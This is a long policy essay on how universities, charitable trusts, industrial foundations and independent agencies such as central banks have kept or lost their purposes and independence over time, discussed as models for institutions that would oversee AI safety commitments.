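American colleges lost their religious purposes without an Act of Parliament, and historians disagree about why. George Marsden's *The Soul of the American University* traces their change from a Protestant establishment to what First Things' *How the Universities Were Lost* summarises as "established nonbelief". Marsden argues that Protestant leaders brought about much of this change themselves. They wanted their universities to serve the whole country, and the broad, moral Christianity they adopted for that purpose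 gave later leaders little reason to keep anyone out. Christianity Today's *Why Christ Was Expelled* (1994) praises Marsden for not treating the change as simple betrayal. By 1988 Duke University's mission statement said that the university "cherishes its historic ties" with the Methodist Church while remaining nonsectarian.

James Burtchaell, a Catholic priest and theologian, is angrier and blames particular people more. In First Things' *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College (II)*, he describes educators who, between about 1870 and 1910, feared that churchmen would obstruct academic reform. They removed their colleges from church control and tied campus life to a generic Christianity instead of an actual church. The next generation of professors had no interest in either. The Christian Century's *Rest not in peace*, a review of his later book, points out that he uses Christian distinctiveness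 as the main test of a college's health, and a college that left its church fails that test even if it became much better academically.

A third explanation is money. From 1906 the Carnegie Foundation paid pensions only to professors at colleges free of denominational control, and several colleges cut their church ties to qualify.

These explanations are hard to separate, but all of them involve appointments. Catholic universities provide a partial test, since many kept their church ties but let departments hire the best scholar they could find. By the 1990s these universities were drifting too. An AI safety centre that hired only on publications would run the same risk, because after thirty years its staff would hold whatever views were common among well-published researchers.

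### The Future of Humanity Institute

The closest AI example also comes from Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, initially for three years. It studied large questions about the future of civilisation, including the risk of extinction, and helped start the fields of AI alignment and AI governance. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, while the university has been teaching for more than 800 years.

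In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. The institute accepted some of the blame in its final report, in which Sandberg wrote that it had not invested enough in university politics. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a forum post, includes his comparison of the institute to a colourful fish that outgrew its hole and could enlarge it only by upsetting the neighbours.

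The university's account is much shorter. A statement that the same post reproduces calls the closure a "difficult decision" and praises the institute's contribution, but does not explain the decision. Outsiders therefore know one side's story in some detail and the other's hardly at all. (Sandberg himself warned, in an extract that Pablo (2024) posted in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that his report would be neither unbiased nor complete.)

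Whichever side was more at fault, Oxford's protections did not extend to the institute. It had no charter of its own and could not hire without the faculty's permission. Outside funding could not protect it once the faculty had stopped it from raising more. Closing it took only an ordinary administrative decision.

Although the institute closed, AI companies, government agencies and other research centres now pursue questions that it once studied almost alone, according to its closing statement. That is close to success for a research programme, but if the institute had been responsible for inspecting something or releasing something on a set date, that work would have stopped when it closed.

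### Harvard and the federal government

A university is harder to close than an institute, but a large funder can still put great pressure on it. On 11 April 2025 the U.S. federal government sent Harvard a list of conditions for keeping its federal funding. Harvard would have to reduce the power of students, untenured staff and activist professors, and give the government its hiring and admissions data until at least the end of 2028. An outside auditor acceptable to the government would check every department for "viewpoint diversity", and any department that lacked it would have to hire new professors who provided it.

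Harvard refused the government's demands on 14 April 2025, and within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants. In September a federal judge ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and ignored the procedures of civil rights law (Burroughs, 2025, *Memorandum and Order*). She found that Harvard had tolerated antisemitism for too long, but that the government had used the issue as a "smokescreen". She cancelled the cuts and permanently barred the government from repeating them in retaliation for speech.

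The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes them as sceptical of the government's main argument, that the dispute concerns contracts and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. The government's lawyer also said the grant terms allow it to stop paying "for any policy reason". No ruling had appeared by early December. Burroughs had warned that the law on which court should hear such cases might change.

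So far Harvard has kept its independence in court, but its endowment of more than $50 billion gave it unusual means to do so. Columbia, which also lost federal grants, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million to settle. The government froze Harvard's grants within hours, but the first court ruling took almost five months, longer than many research groups could pay their staff. Labaree notes that most of an American university's income is free of state control, but research grants are not, and those grants would probably pay for much of the AI safety work.

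### Money from AI companies

AI companies influence universities through grants, jobs and computing power. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) found that, at four leading universities, most of the computer science professors whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. It shows that conflicts of interest are common, but doesn't measure how often they change results. Funders may also influence research without changing results, by affecting which questions researchers ask.

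Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. An academic who wants to test such a model usually needs its developer's cooperation, and may hope to work for that developer later.

Donors can also have ties to AI companies. Elon Musk gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1 million for AI research in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. The gift is not evidence that he influenced the institute's work, but a body that judges AI companies should not depend on their owners for funding.

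### Archives, experts and evaluators

Universities could keep the evidence relating to AI safety commitments, but they cannot enter a laboratory, stop a training run or fine a developer, and most would not want to. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) deposited its final report in Oxford's research archive on 12 April, four days before the institute closed. Oxford closed the institute but still holds the report. The same archive could keep the records suggested earlier for abbeys, again with copies in several countries.

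Universities could also employ people who are free to say that a safety test has become useless or that a company has reinterpreted its promise. Tenure helps because it lets professors criticise a company or a minister without losing their jobs. But the posts, preferably spread across several universities, need their own endowment and a published limit on how much of the money may come from any one government or company. Outsiders should also help choose who is appointed, because a department choosing alone will eventually fill the posts with people who work on something else.

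Training evaluators is the job that fits a university best. Any inspectorate that lasts fifty years will have to replace its whole staff at least once, and universities already enroll new students every year as a matter of routine. They will teach AI evaluation for as long as students can find work in it, so the inspectorate has to exist outside the universities and pay well enough to compete with the companies it inspects.

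## Charitable trusts and foundations

An endowed post or an independent inspectorate needs money that its sponsors cannot quietly take back. The usual legal device for this is the charitable trust. A donor gives property to trustees, who hold title to it but must spend it on the charitable purpose written in the deed. Nobody owns a trust the way shareholders own a company, so no majority of owners can vote to change its purpose or share out the money. Trustees who take the assets for themselves or spend them on something else break a legal duty, and a court can remove them or make them repay the loss. A charitable trust may also last for ever, whereas private trusts traditionally had to end within a few generations.

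The people a charity serves often cannot sue, because they are children, strangers or not yet born. In the United States the state's attorney general may sue on their behalf.

A charitable trust's purpose can become obsolete long before its money runs out. Under the doctrine of cy près (old French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a gift to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impracticable. A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how trustees run a trust while keeping its purpose the same. The president who revoked the Biden order didn't need a court's approval, but trustees who want either kind of change have to persuade a judge, who gives reasons in public.

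Changing a charitable trust's purpose has become somewhat easier. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, note that the Uniform Trust Code, a model law of 2000, also permits cy près where a purpose has become "wasteful". That helps when a trust has grown far larger than its purpose requires, but it could threaten a fund that is meant to wait, such as one for the victims of an AI accident, which would look wasteful in every year without an accident.

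### Benjamin Franklin's two hundred years

Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, in funds meant to run for 200 years. DeLeon (1993), in *Divvying Up Ben*, traces the idea to a French parody of Franklin's optimism, in which a man leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin thanked the parody's author for the idea.

Franklin's managers were to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. At 5% compound interest, money grows about 131-fold in a century, so Franklin expected each city's fund to reach £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He expected that to grow to £4,061,000, which he left to the city and state governments to spend as they chose, "not presuming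 to carry my views farther".

Boston's fund held about $391,000 in July 1891. Franklin had forecast the equivalent of $582,000 at the 1791 exchange rate, but the fund had still grown by 4.6% a year. Growth slowed to about 4% in the second century, and the fund finished with $4,646,613 instead of the roughly $18 million he had forecast. Reducing annual growth by one percentage point for a century cuts the final sum by more than 60%. Philadelphia's fund finished with $2,256,952. Prices had risen many times over since 1790, so both sums bought much less than Franklin would have imagined.

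The loans failed much sooner than the fund did. By 1836 less than 6% of Boston's money was on loan to craftsmen, and the managers made their last such loan in 1886. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), attributed the decline in lending to a shortage of guarantors, changes in the economy and the decline of apprenticeship. For about a century the managers kept most of the money with an insurance company. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. The historian Bruce Yenawine told DeLeon that he thought this was closer to what Franklin wanted, so Philadelphia may have been the more faithful trustee, though it had less than half as much money as Boston.

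It even became unclear who was in charge. Franklin had named the selectmen, Boston's governing officers, and the ministers of three churches. When Boston became a city in 1822, it abolished its selectmen, and the aldermen took their place. Swett recounts in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* that a court decided in 1903 that the aldermen had never had authority over the fund, and appointed new managers. By then Franklin's heirs had sued for the money and lost, and the share for public works had been sitting with the city treasurer for almost ten years. That share finally paid for a technical school, which opened in 1908.

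That school then tried to get the rest. In 1958 the legislature voted to end the trust early and give the school the money, if the court agreed. The court refused, holding that Franklin had wanted to help craftsmen and also make a gift to the public in 1991, and that only judges could decide whether a trust had served its purpose. A 1977 bill would have promised the money to Boston University, but the judges advised that this was an unconstitutional use of cy près by the legislature. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts turned the school down again and ordered the managers to pay the city and the state, as the will required.

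A note on an online copy of Nealon (1993) cites the school's dean as saying that the legislature then gave the school the money anyway, which it was by then entitled to do. In Philadelphia, the mayor had suggested a party with Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin, but a judge approved a plan to help high-school graduates enter trades and applied sciences.

The release date and recipients Franklin chose held for two centuries, despite two attempts by a legislature to change them. His instructions for using the money in the meantime were out of date within fifty years, because his detailed descriptions of the borrowers, guarantors and managers no longer fit.

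### Buck, Barnes and Girard

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her estate to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. The estate was mostly shares in an oil company, and when Shell bought the company in 1979, the gift grew from roughly $10 million to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, and the trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, asked a court to let it spend part of the income in poorer counties nearby. California's attorney general opposed the request. In 1986 the judge refused it because spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable, even though it might well have done more good elsewhere.

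Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, left a collection of modern paintings to a foundation that taught art in a suburb of Philadelphia. He required every picture to stay where he had hung it. By 2002 the trustees were running out of money and wanted to move the collection to the city centre. Richer foundations had offered to help raise $150 million for a new gallery there. A judge allowed the move in 2004 as a deviation from his terms, reasoning that the foundation might otherwise fail. The new building, which opened in 2012, reproduces Barnes's rooms and his arrangement of the pictures. Opponents thought cheaper rescues had been available. Earlier in the case, the judge had complained that the attorney general's office supported the trustees instead of testing their evidence.

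The Barnes case is more worrying for an AI trust. Donors could offer to rescue an underfunded trust on condition that it change its terms, and its trustees would truthfully tell a court that the change was necessary. An AI trust needs enough money to refuse such offers.

Stephen Girard, a merchant who died in 1831, left a fortune to the city of Philadelphia for a school for "poor male white orphans". In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city board running the school could not lawfully exclude black boys. Pennsylvania's courts then replaced the board with private trustees so that the exclusion could continue. Protesters picketed the school for seven months in 1965, and the exclusion lasted until a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 1968. The school admitted its first girl in 1984.

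Trust law protected Girard's exclusion just as it protected Mrs Buck's preference for Marin. The local judges followed the donor's wishes, and it took constitutional law from outside to stop them. An AI trust could have a similar fault that nobody sees yet, such as a definition of "humanity's benefit" that excludes people or other beings whom later generations think obviously count. Its deed should therefore make the purpose hard to abandon for money but leave some way to correct a moral mistake.

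These three cases are well known because people fought over them. Most trusts never come before a judge, so the cases provide little evidence of how often trustees drift from a trust's purpose when nobody objects.

### Foundations that control companies

Some trusts and foundations own a controlling share of a business. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, endowed a boarding school for poor children through such a trust. When Klick and Sitkoff studied the trust, it held about 30% of the Hershey Company's shares and more than 75% of the votes. Over half of its $8.8 billion in assets was in the company, and its school had 1,700 pupils.

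In July 2002 the trustees announced that they planned to sell the controlling stake and spread their investments. An investigation by the state attorney general's office had helped prompt the plan. But the people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs, and the attorney general, Michael Fisher, was running for governor. He and his opponent both opposed the sale. Fisher conceded in court that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, but he argued that the public was its ultimate beneficiary and that a sale would harm the town. The trustees replied that the deed named only the school. On 4 September a judge temporarily blocked the sale. Newspapers quoted lawyers who expected the trustees to win on appeal, but the trustees abandoned the sale later that month.

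Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of blocking the sale with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement expected from the market that day. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the plan to sell became public, over 25% more than expected. When the trustees abandoned the plan, the shares fell by nearly 12% more than expected. They infer that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of that, equal to 15% of its value or some $67,000 for every resident of Hershey.

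One company and two main dates are a weak basis for such exact figures, though Klick and Sitkoff also checked them against competitors' shares. Part of the rise may have reflected a hope that some buyer would overpay. Losing the overpayment would still hurt the school, as they say, but society would lose less than $2.7 billion, because an overpayment only moves money from one set of shareholders to another. The estimate also leaves out whatever the town gained. Still, the episode is hard to see as a defence of the children for whom Hershey set up the trust.

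Foundations of this sort are much more common in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* describes them as bodies without owners or shareholders, whose bylaws fix a lasting mission, partly commercial and partly philanthropic. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies that such foundations owned from 2003 to 2012 with about 50,000 others. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past age 40, against 10% for the others.

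If the yearly risk were constant, those figures would mean hazard rates of about 3% and 5.6%. The foundations' companies did better, but at 3% a year only 22% would last fifty years. (The study counts some mergers as endings, and a foundation can outlive its company.)

Some of the advantage arises because founders normally donate companies that are already doing well, so businesses that fail young rarely become foundation-owned. In the researchers' regression, which allowed for size, profitability and industry, the odds of closing or merging in a given year were about 36% lower for foundation-owned companies than for all others, and 58% lower among large companies. The difference between foundation-owned and family-owned companies, however, was too small to distinguish from chance, so the benefit may come from having a patient owner of any kind. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in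 a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research.

The same study found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often, but that this difference disappeared after a year of losses. Patient owners can evidently act quickly when they are unhappy with results. Novo Nordisk was very profitable in 2025, but it was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and had already replaced its chief executive. Its foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes, wanted to change much of the board at once, while the directors preferred to renew it gradually. In October the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including the foundation's own chairman as chairman of the board.

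A foundation can have real power over a very large company, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power to get better commercial results, which most other shareholders wanted too. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the same is true of such foundations generally. The Hershey trust needs dividends to run its school. Three of the Novo foundation's four objectives are to fund research, hospitals and other good causes. The fourth is to give the company a stable basis, which the foundation does simply by keeping control. Both do well when their companies make money, so neither has regularly had to choose between its mission and profit. A trust that sometimes had to stop a profitable AI model would face that choice regularly.

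The Hershey trust is a partial exception, since its trustees gave up a great deal of money in 2002. They did so for the town, under pressure from a politician, even though they believed their duty required the opposite.

### Who makes trustees keep their word

Attorneys general have many duties besides overseeing charities. A survey published in 2016 by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time posts for charity oversight across all the states, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time post. Much of their work ends in a letter or a private settlement, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often they act. But an office with one half-time employee cannot read the accounts of every charity in its state, let alone evaluate an AI company's safety tests.

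Klick and Sitkoff point to a problem of incentives, which more staff would not solve. Most state attorneys general are elected, and supervising charities wins them few votes, so they have little reason to look at an ordinary trust. When a trust is important enough for voters to care about, an attorney general has a strong reason to act, but perhaps not to further the trust's purpose.

An attorney general's office may also have its own stake in a trust it oversees. Nealon reported that the Massachusetts attorney general was responsible for overseeing Franklin's fund in 1993 and also represented the state, which stood to receive about three-quarters of it. In that case, what the law required happened to match the state's interest.

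Other people usually cannot sue to enforce a trust's terms. When former pupils of the Hershey school challenged the trust's management, a court ruled that they had no standing to sue. In a passage quoted by the Capital Research Center, the court called their concern "real and commendable" but said that Hershey had not planned for a "shadow board" of graduates. By 2008, almost half the states let donors sue as well as the attorney general. That helps while the donor is alive and still believes in the purpose, but an AI company that has come to regret its gift may prefer not to enforce it.

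The attorneys general of Delaware and California took on a much larger task of this kind when they set terms for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack "the will, the means or the political clout" to enforce the mission. Judges gave Franklin's trust better protection. They didn't have to win an election over it, and they ruled against the legislature twice, but judges can act only when someone brings a case.

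### Money, records and vetoes

A trust would have suited OpenAI's pledge of computing power quite well. The company could have paid an agreed sum each year to trustees with a duty to spend it on controlling advanced AI, and it would have needed a court's permission to take the money back. The deed should state the amount in money or as a share of the company's spending, because particular chips would soon go out of date. It should also let the trustees change the research programme but not its aim.

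Trusts are equally good for keeping records and for holding promised benefits, such as a share of AI profits to be released to the public after a certain date. A trust could pay the abbeys and university archives that keep copies of safety tests, and sue a company that broke a contract to hand over the originals. If the release depends on an event rather than a date, the deed must specify who decides whether the event has happened.

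If the promised benefit consists of shares in the AI company, the trust will gain value as the company does. Its trustees would then have the same interest in profit as Hershey's trustees, so they should not also judge whether a model is safe. A separate trust, with different trustees and no shares in the company, could make that judgment. Running two trusts would cost little more than running one.

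Holding a veto over a powerful company is much harder for a trust. The legal power is easy to create through voting shares or a contract, and purpose trusts such as Anthropic's need not be charitable. But the Hershey trustees had three-quarters of the votes, a deed that supported them and a good chance of winning on appeal, and they still gave way within two months to opposition from a small town and two candidates for governor. Trustees who blocked a leading AI model would face pressure from investors, thousands of employees with shares, and perhaps a national government that wanted the model. They would need their own technical staff to know when to refuse, and the deed should give several outside bodies, in more than one state, the right to sue if the trustees never refuse.

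## Central banks and other independent agencies

A legislature, unlike a donor, can give a steward the legal power to make a company obey, but a later legislature or president can take that power away. Governments have worked hardest on this problem in monetary policy, where many have given control of interest rates to a central bank whose leaders they cannot easily dismiss.

Sweden's Riksbank dates from 1668 and the Bank of England from 1694, but their modern independence is recent. The Bank of England was a private company until 1946 and often set its own interest rate before the world wars. Ministers then had the final say for half a century, until the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank control of interest rates in May 1997, an arrangement that has now lasted 29 years. Sweden's reform took effect in 1999. The Bank of England's older promise, to exchange its notes for gold, failed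 under pressure. The Bank suspended it from 1797 to 1821 because of war with France, and again in 1914, and Britain abandoned gold for good in 1931.

### Why hand the decision to someone else

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned Kydland and Prescott's argument about broken promises into a small model. A policymaker wants to keep this loss as low as possible:

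Loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The number a measures how much the policymaker dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it values the temporary rise in jobs and output when inflation is higher than people expected.

The policymaker chooses inflation after the public's expectations are fixed. One more point of inflation does aπ of harm and brings b of benefit, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But the public can work this out and expects b/a from the start. Because the inflation surprises nobody, the country gets it without any rise in output.

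With a = 1 and b = 4, inflation is 4% and the loss is 8. A policymaker that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0. Announcing zero inflation does not work, because if people believed it, the policymaker could reduce its loss to −8 by choosing 4%.

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 4 and society's is 1, inflation falls to 1% and society loses only 0.5 by its own measure. The model also includes shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a banker who cared only about inflation would allow too much unemployment in response to them. The best appointee therefore dislikes inflation more than the public does but still gives some weight to unemployment.

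McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem. A government that can dismiss the banker still faces the same temptation, and the public knows it. On this view, Rogoff's solution works only to the extent that the rules protect the banker from dismissal.

### Relaxing a safety rule

In an AI version of the model, π is the amount by which a developer or government relaxes a safety rule, and πᵉ is the amount others expected. The harm grows faster than the relaxation does. The developer or government gains by relaxing the rule further than others expected, while rivals hold back and legislators postpone a statute because they trusted the rule. If everyone expects the rule to be relaxed, rivals don't hold back, and the developer takes on the danger without the advantage. A regulator who cares more about the harm would leave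 everyone better off, including the developer.

The comparison with monetary policy fails in one important respect, which is that a government gains from loosening monetary policy only when the public is surprised, whereas a government that relaxes a safety rule to get a powerful military model gains whether or not anyone expected it. If the gain is b for each unit of relaxation regardless of expectations, the government prefers, on the whole, to relax by b/a, and a stricter regulator would be overruling it rather than helping it keep a promise. The case for the regulator must then rest on harm to people to whom the government gives too little weight, such as foreigners or later generations.

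Inflation also has an agreed measure, which statistical offices publish every month. The Bank of England's target is 2%, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor there, argues that legislators should delegate only where they can set a goal that outsiders can monitor. AI safety has no comparable measure. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year under a lax regulator and 0.1% under a good one. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% under the lax regulator and 99% under the good one, so the public could learn almost nothing from a clean record. Incident counts and test results would help, but tests go out of date within a few years, and a regulator whose reputation depends on them has a reason to keep the easy ones.

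A central bank mostly carries out its own policy. It sets the rates at which it lends and pays interest, and market rates follow. If it sets them wrong, it can usually correct the mistake within a year or two. An AI regulator, by contrast, has to make others stop doing something profitable, and it cannot recall model weights that a developer has published.

### Does independence work?

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades, based on who appoints the governor, for how long, who can dismiss him, who decides policy and how much the bank must lend to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing countries, because practice there often departed from the law.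 In developing countries, the turnover of governors was a better indicator of actual independence. Argentina, for example, changed its governor an average of 0.93 times a year, regardless of the term set by law.

Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Spain and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with more independent banks. Economists sometimes called this result a "free lunch", and it helped persuade many governments to make their central banks independent in the 1990s.

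Adam Posen doubted that independence caused low inflation. He argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that low inflation needs a political constituency that wants it, above all a strong financial sector. This constituency obtains an independent central bank and also defends its decisions. After Posen controlled for the financial sector's opposition to inflation, the bank's legal independence explained little. A comparison of sixteen countries can't settle this, because countries such as Germany and Spain differed in many ways besides their central bank laws. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Acemoglu and colleagues, followed countries through reforms and found that independence reduced inflation most where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians under weak constraints ignored the new law, and policy was already fairly good where constraints were strong.

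If Posen is even partly right, an AI regulator needs backers who are rich, organised and consistently worried. Banks and bondholders lose money from inflation straight away, whereas the richest groups with an interest in AI mostly gain from looser rules, at least in the short run. Insurers who had to pay for AI accidents might eventually support an AI regulator as banks support central banks, but no such group yet has comparable influence.

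Politicians seem to press central banks more than the laws imply. *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (Davide Romelli, 2024) covered 155 countries over a century and found that legal independence was still rising. But *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Carola Binder, 2021), which used country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018, found that roughly a tenth of them came under pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy, and that legal independence did not reliably prevent this.

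For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel collected records of U.S. presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 such contacts and Bill Clinton had six. Not every meeting involves pressure, so Drechsel used the months before the 1972 election, when Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, is well documented, to identify pressure in the data. He estimates that such pressure raised prices for years and had no lasting effect on output, much as Barro and Gordon's model predicts. The estimate relies heavily on one president and one chairman, but Nixon did get the policy he wanted without dismissing anyone.

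### Turkey

A 2001 law gave Turkey's central bank control of its monetary policy instruments. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, took over the power to appoint its governor by decree. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, Murat Uysal in November 2020 and Naci Ağbal in March 2021. Ağbal had been in office for four months and had raised the main interest rate to 19% two days before his dismissal.

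His successor cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021 and later to 8.5%. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, while inflation in the euro area, which also faced rising energy prices that year, peaked at under 11%. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan changed course and appointed a new governor, and by the following March the rate stood at 50%. Counting the new governor's resignation in 2024, the bank changed governors five times in six years, a rate of 0.83 a year, close to Argentina's old record.

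Turkey's central bank kept its name, its building and much of its staff while President Erdoğan dismissed a series of governors. Each new governor could see what had ended a predecessor's career, so Erdoğan did not need to give many instructions. Turkey returned to tight monetary policy after two painful years. If an AI regulator gave in to political pressure for that long, it might be too late to restore effective controls.

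### Two rulings on one day

American law protects the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors better than Turkish practice protected Çetinkaya. They serve staggered 14-year terms, the president may remove them only "for cause", and the Fed has its own income. Until recently, members of dozens of other agencies had similar protection from removal under laws passed by Congress.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most of them. The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct, as the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court upheld his power to dismiss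 them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

The majority did not fully define executive power, but it counted making binding rules, investigating businesses, deciding cases within the agency and suing in the government's name. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause.

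The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the Fed. Cook, who denies wrongdoing, sued. A district judge ordered that she stay in office during the suit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court refused by five votes to four.

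The majority refused on the narrow ground that Trump had given Cook no proper notice and no chance to reply. It also held that judges may review a president's reasons, and that "cause" requires something substantial. How substantial depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The majority did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are enough, and in a footnote it left Trump free to try again.

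The majority also upheld the Fed's protection as constitutional, although neither side had disputed it. It relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were largely free of presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas answered in dissent that those banks had no sovereign power and did not officially set monetary policy. Their history also gives little reassurance that such institutions last. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire after twenty years. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, partly because he could not control the bank, and voters re-elected him.

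Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that the Court treated the Fed differently because a majority of the justices feared the consequences of political control over money. That seems right. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both the majority in Cook's case and the majority that overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The other seven justices each dissented from one of the two rulings. The Fed's position is somewhat firmer than the 5–4 vote in Cook's case suggests, since only one of the four dissenters, Thomas, argued that its protection from removal is unconstitutional. But *Humphrey's Executor* was decided unanimously in 1935, and the Court still overruled it 91 years later.

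### The second attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Trump tried again to dismiss Fed Governor Lisa Cook. In late August 2026 Cook sent the White House a letter denying intentional wrongdoing, as Volkova reported in *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster* (2026). On 7 October Trump created a three-member committee of inquiry to advise whether there is cause to dismiss her. The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) describes the planned hearing as closed to the public and limited to four hours. All three committee members are Trump appointees. One is Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, who, according to Cook's lawyer, had already said that the president has cause.

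In early November both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook*, 2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyer said Cook would not attend the White House hearing and called the committee a façade for a decision already taken. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials have threatened to go ahead without her and to draw adverse inferences from her absence. The hearing is due on 14 December (24/7 Wall St., *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14*, 2026).

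Her refusal is risky because the Supreme Court required an opportunity to respond, which may be in writing only, and the government can now argue that she had one. Her lawyers can reply that the opportunity is worthless if the people deciding have already made up their minds. Brookings points out that the justices did not explain how far a completed process would bind the courts, or whether a governor could keep her seat while she challenged it.

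The for-cause rule has so far kept Cook in office for more than a year after Trump announced her dismissal, but it has not spared her a legal fight, which every other governor has watched. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump also threatened to dismiss the Fed's former chairman, Jerome Powell, if he did not leave the board when his term as chairman ended in May. Powell stayed on as a governor. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Powell but dropped it in April, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not advance the nomination of his successor, Kevin Warsh, until it did. The Senate's power over appointments, rather than the removal statute, protected the Fed in that instance.

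A president who serves eight years can normally fill four of the Federal Reserve Board's seven seats without dismissing anyone, because governors serve 14-year terms and one term expires every two years.

### Government AI safety institutes

The government bodies that test AI models today have much weaker protection than the Fed. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's sits inside a ministry and the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Both relied on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and neither could block a release.

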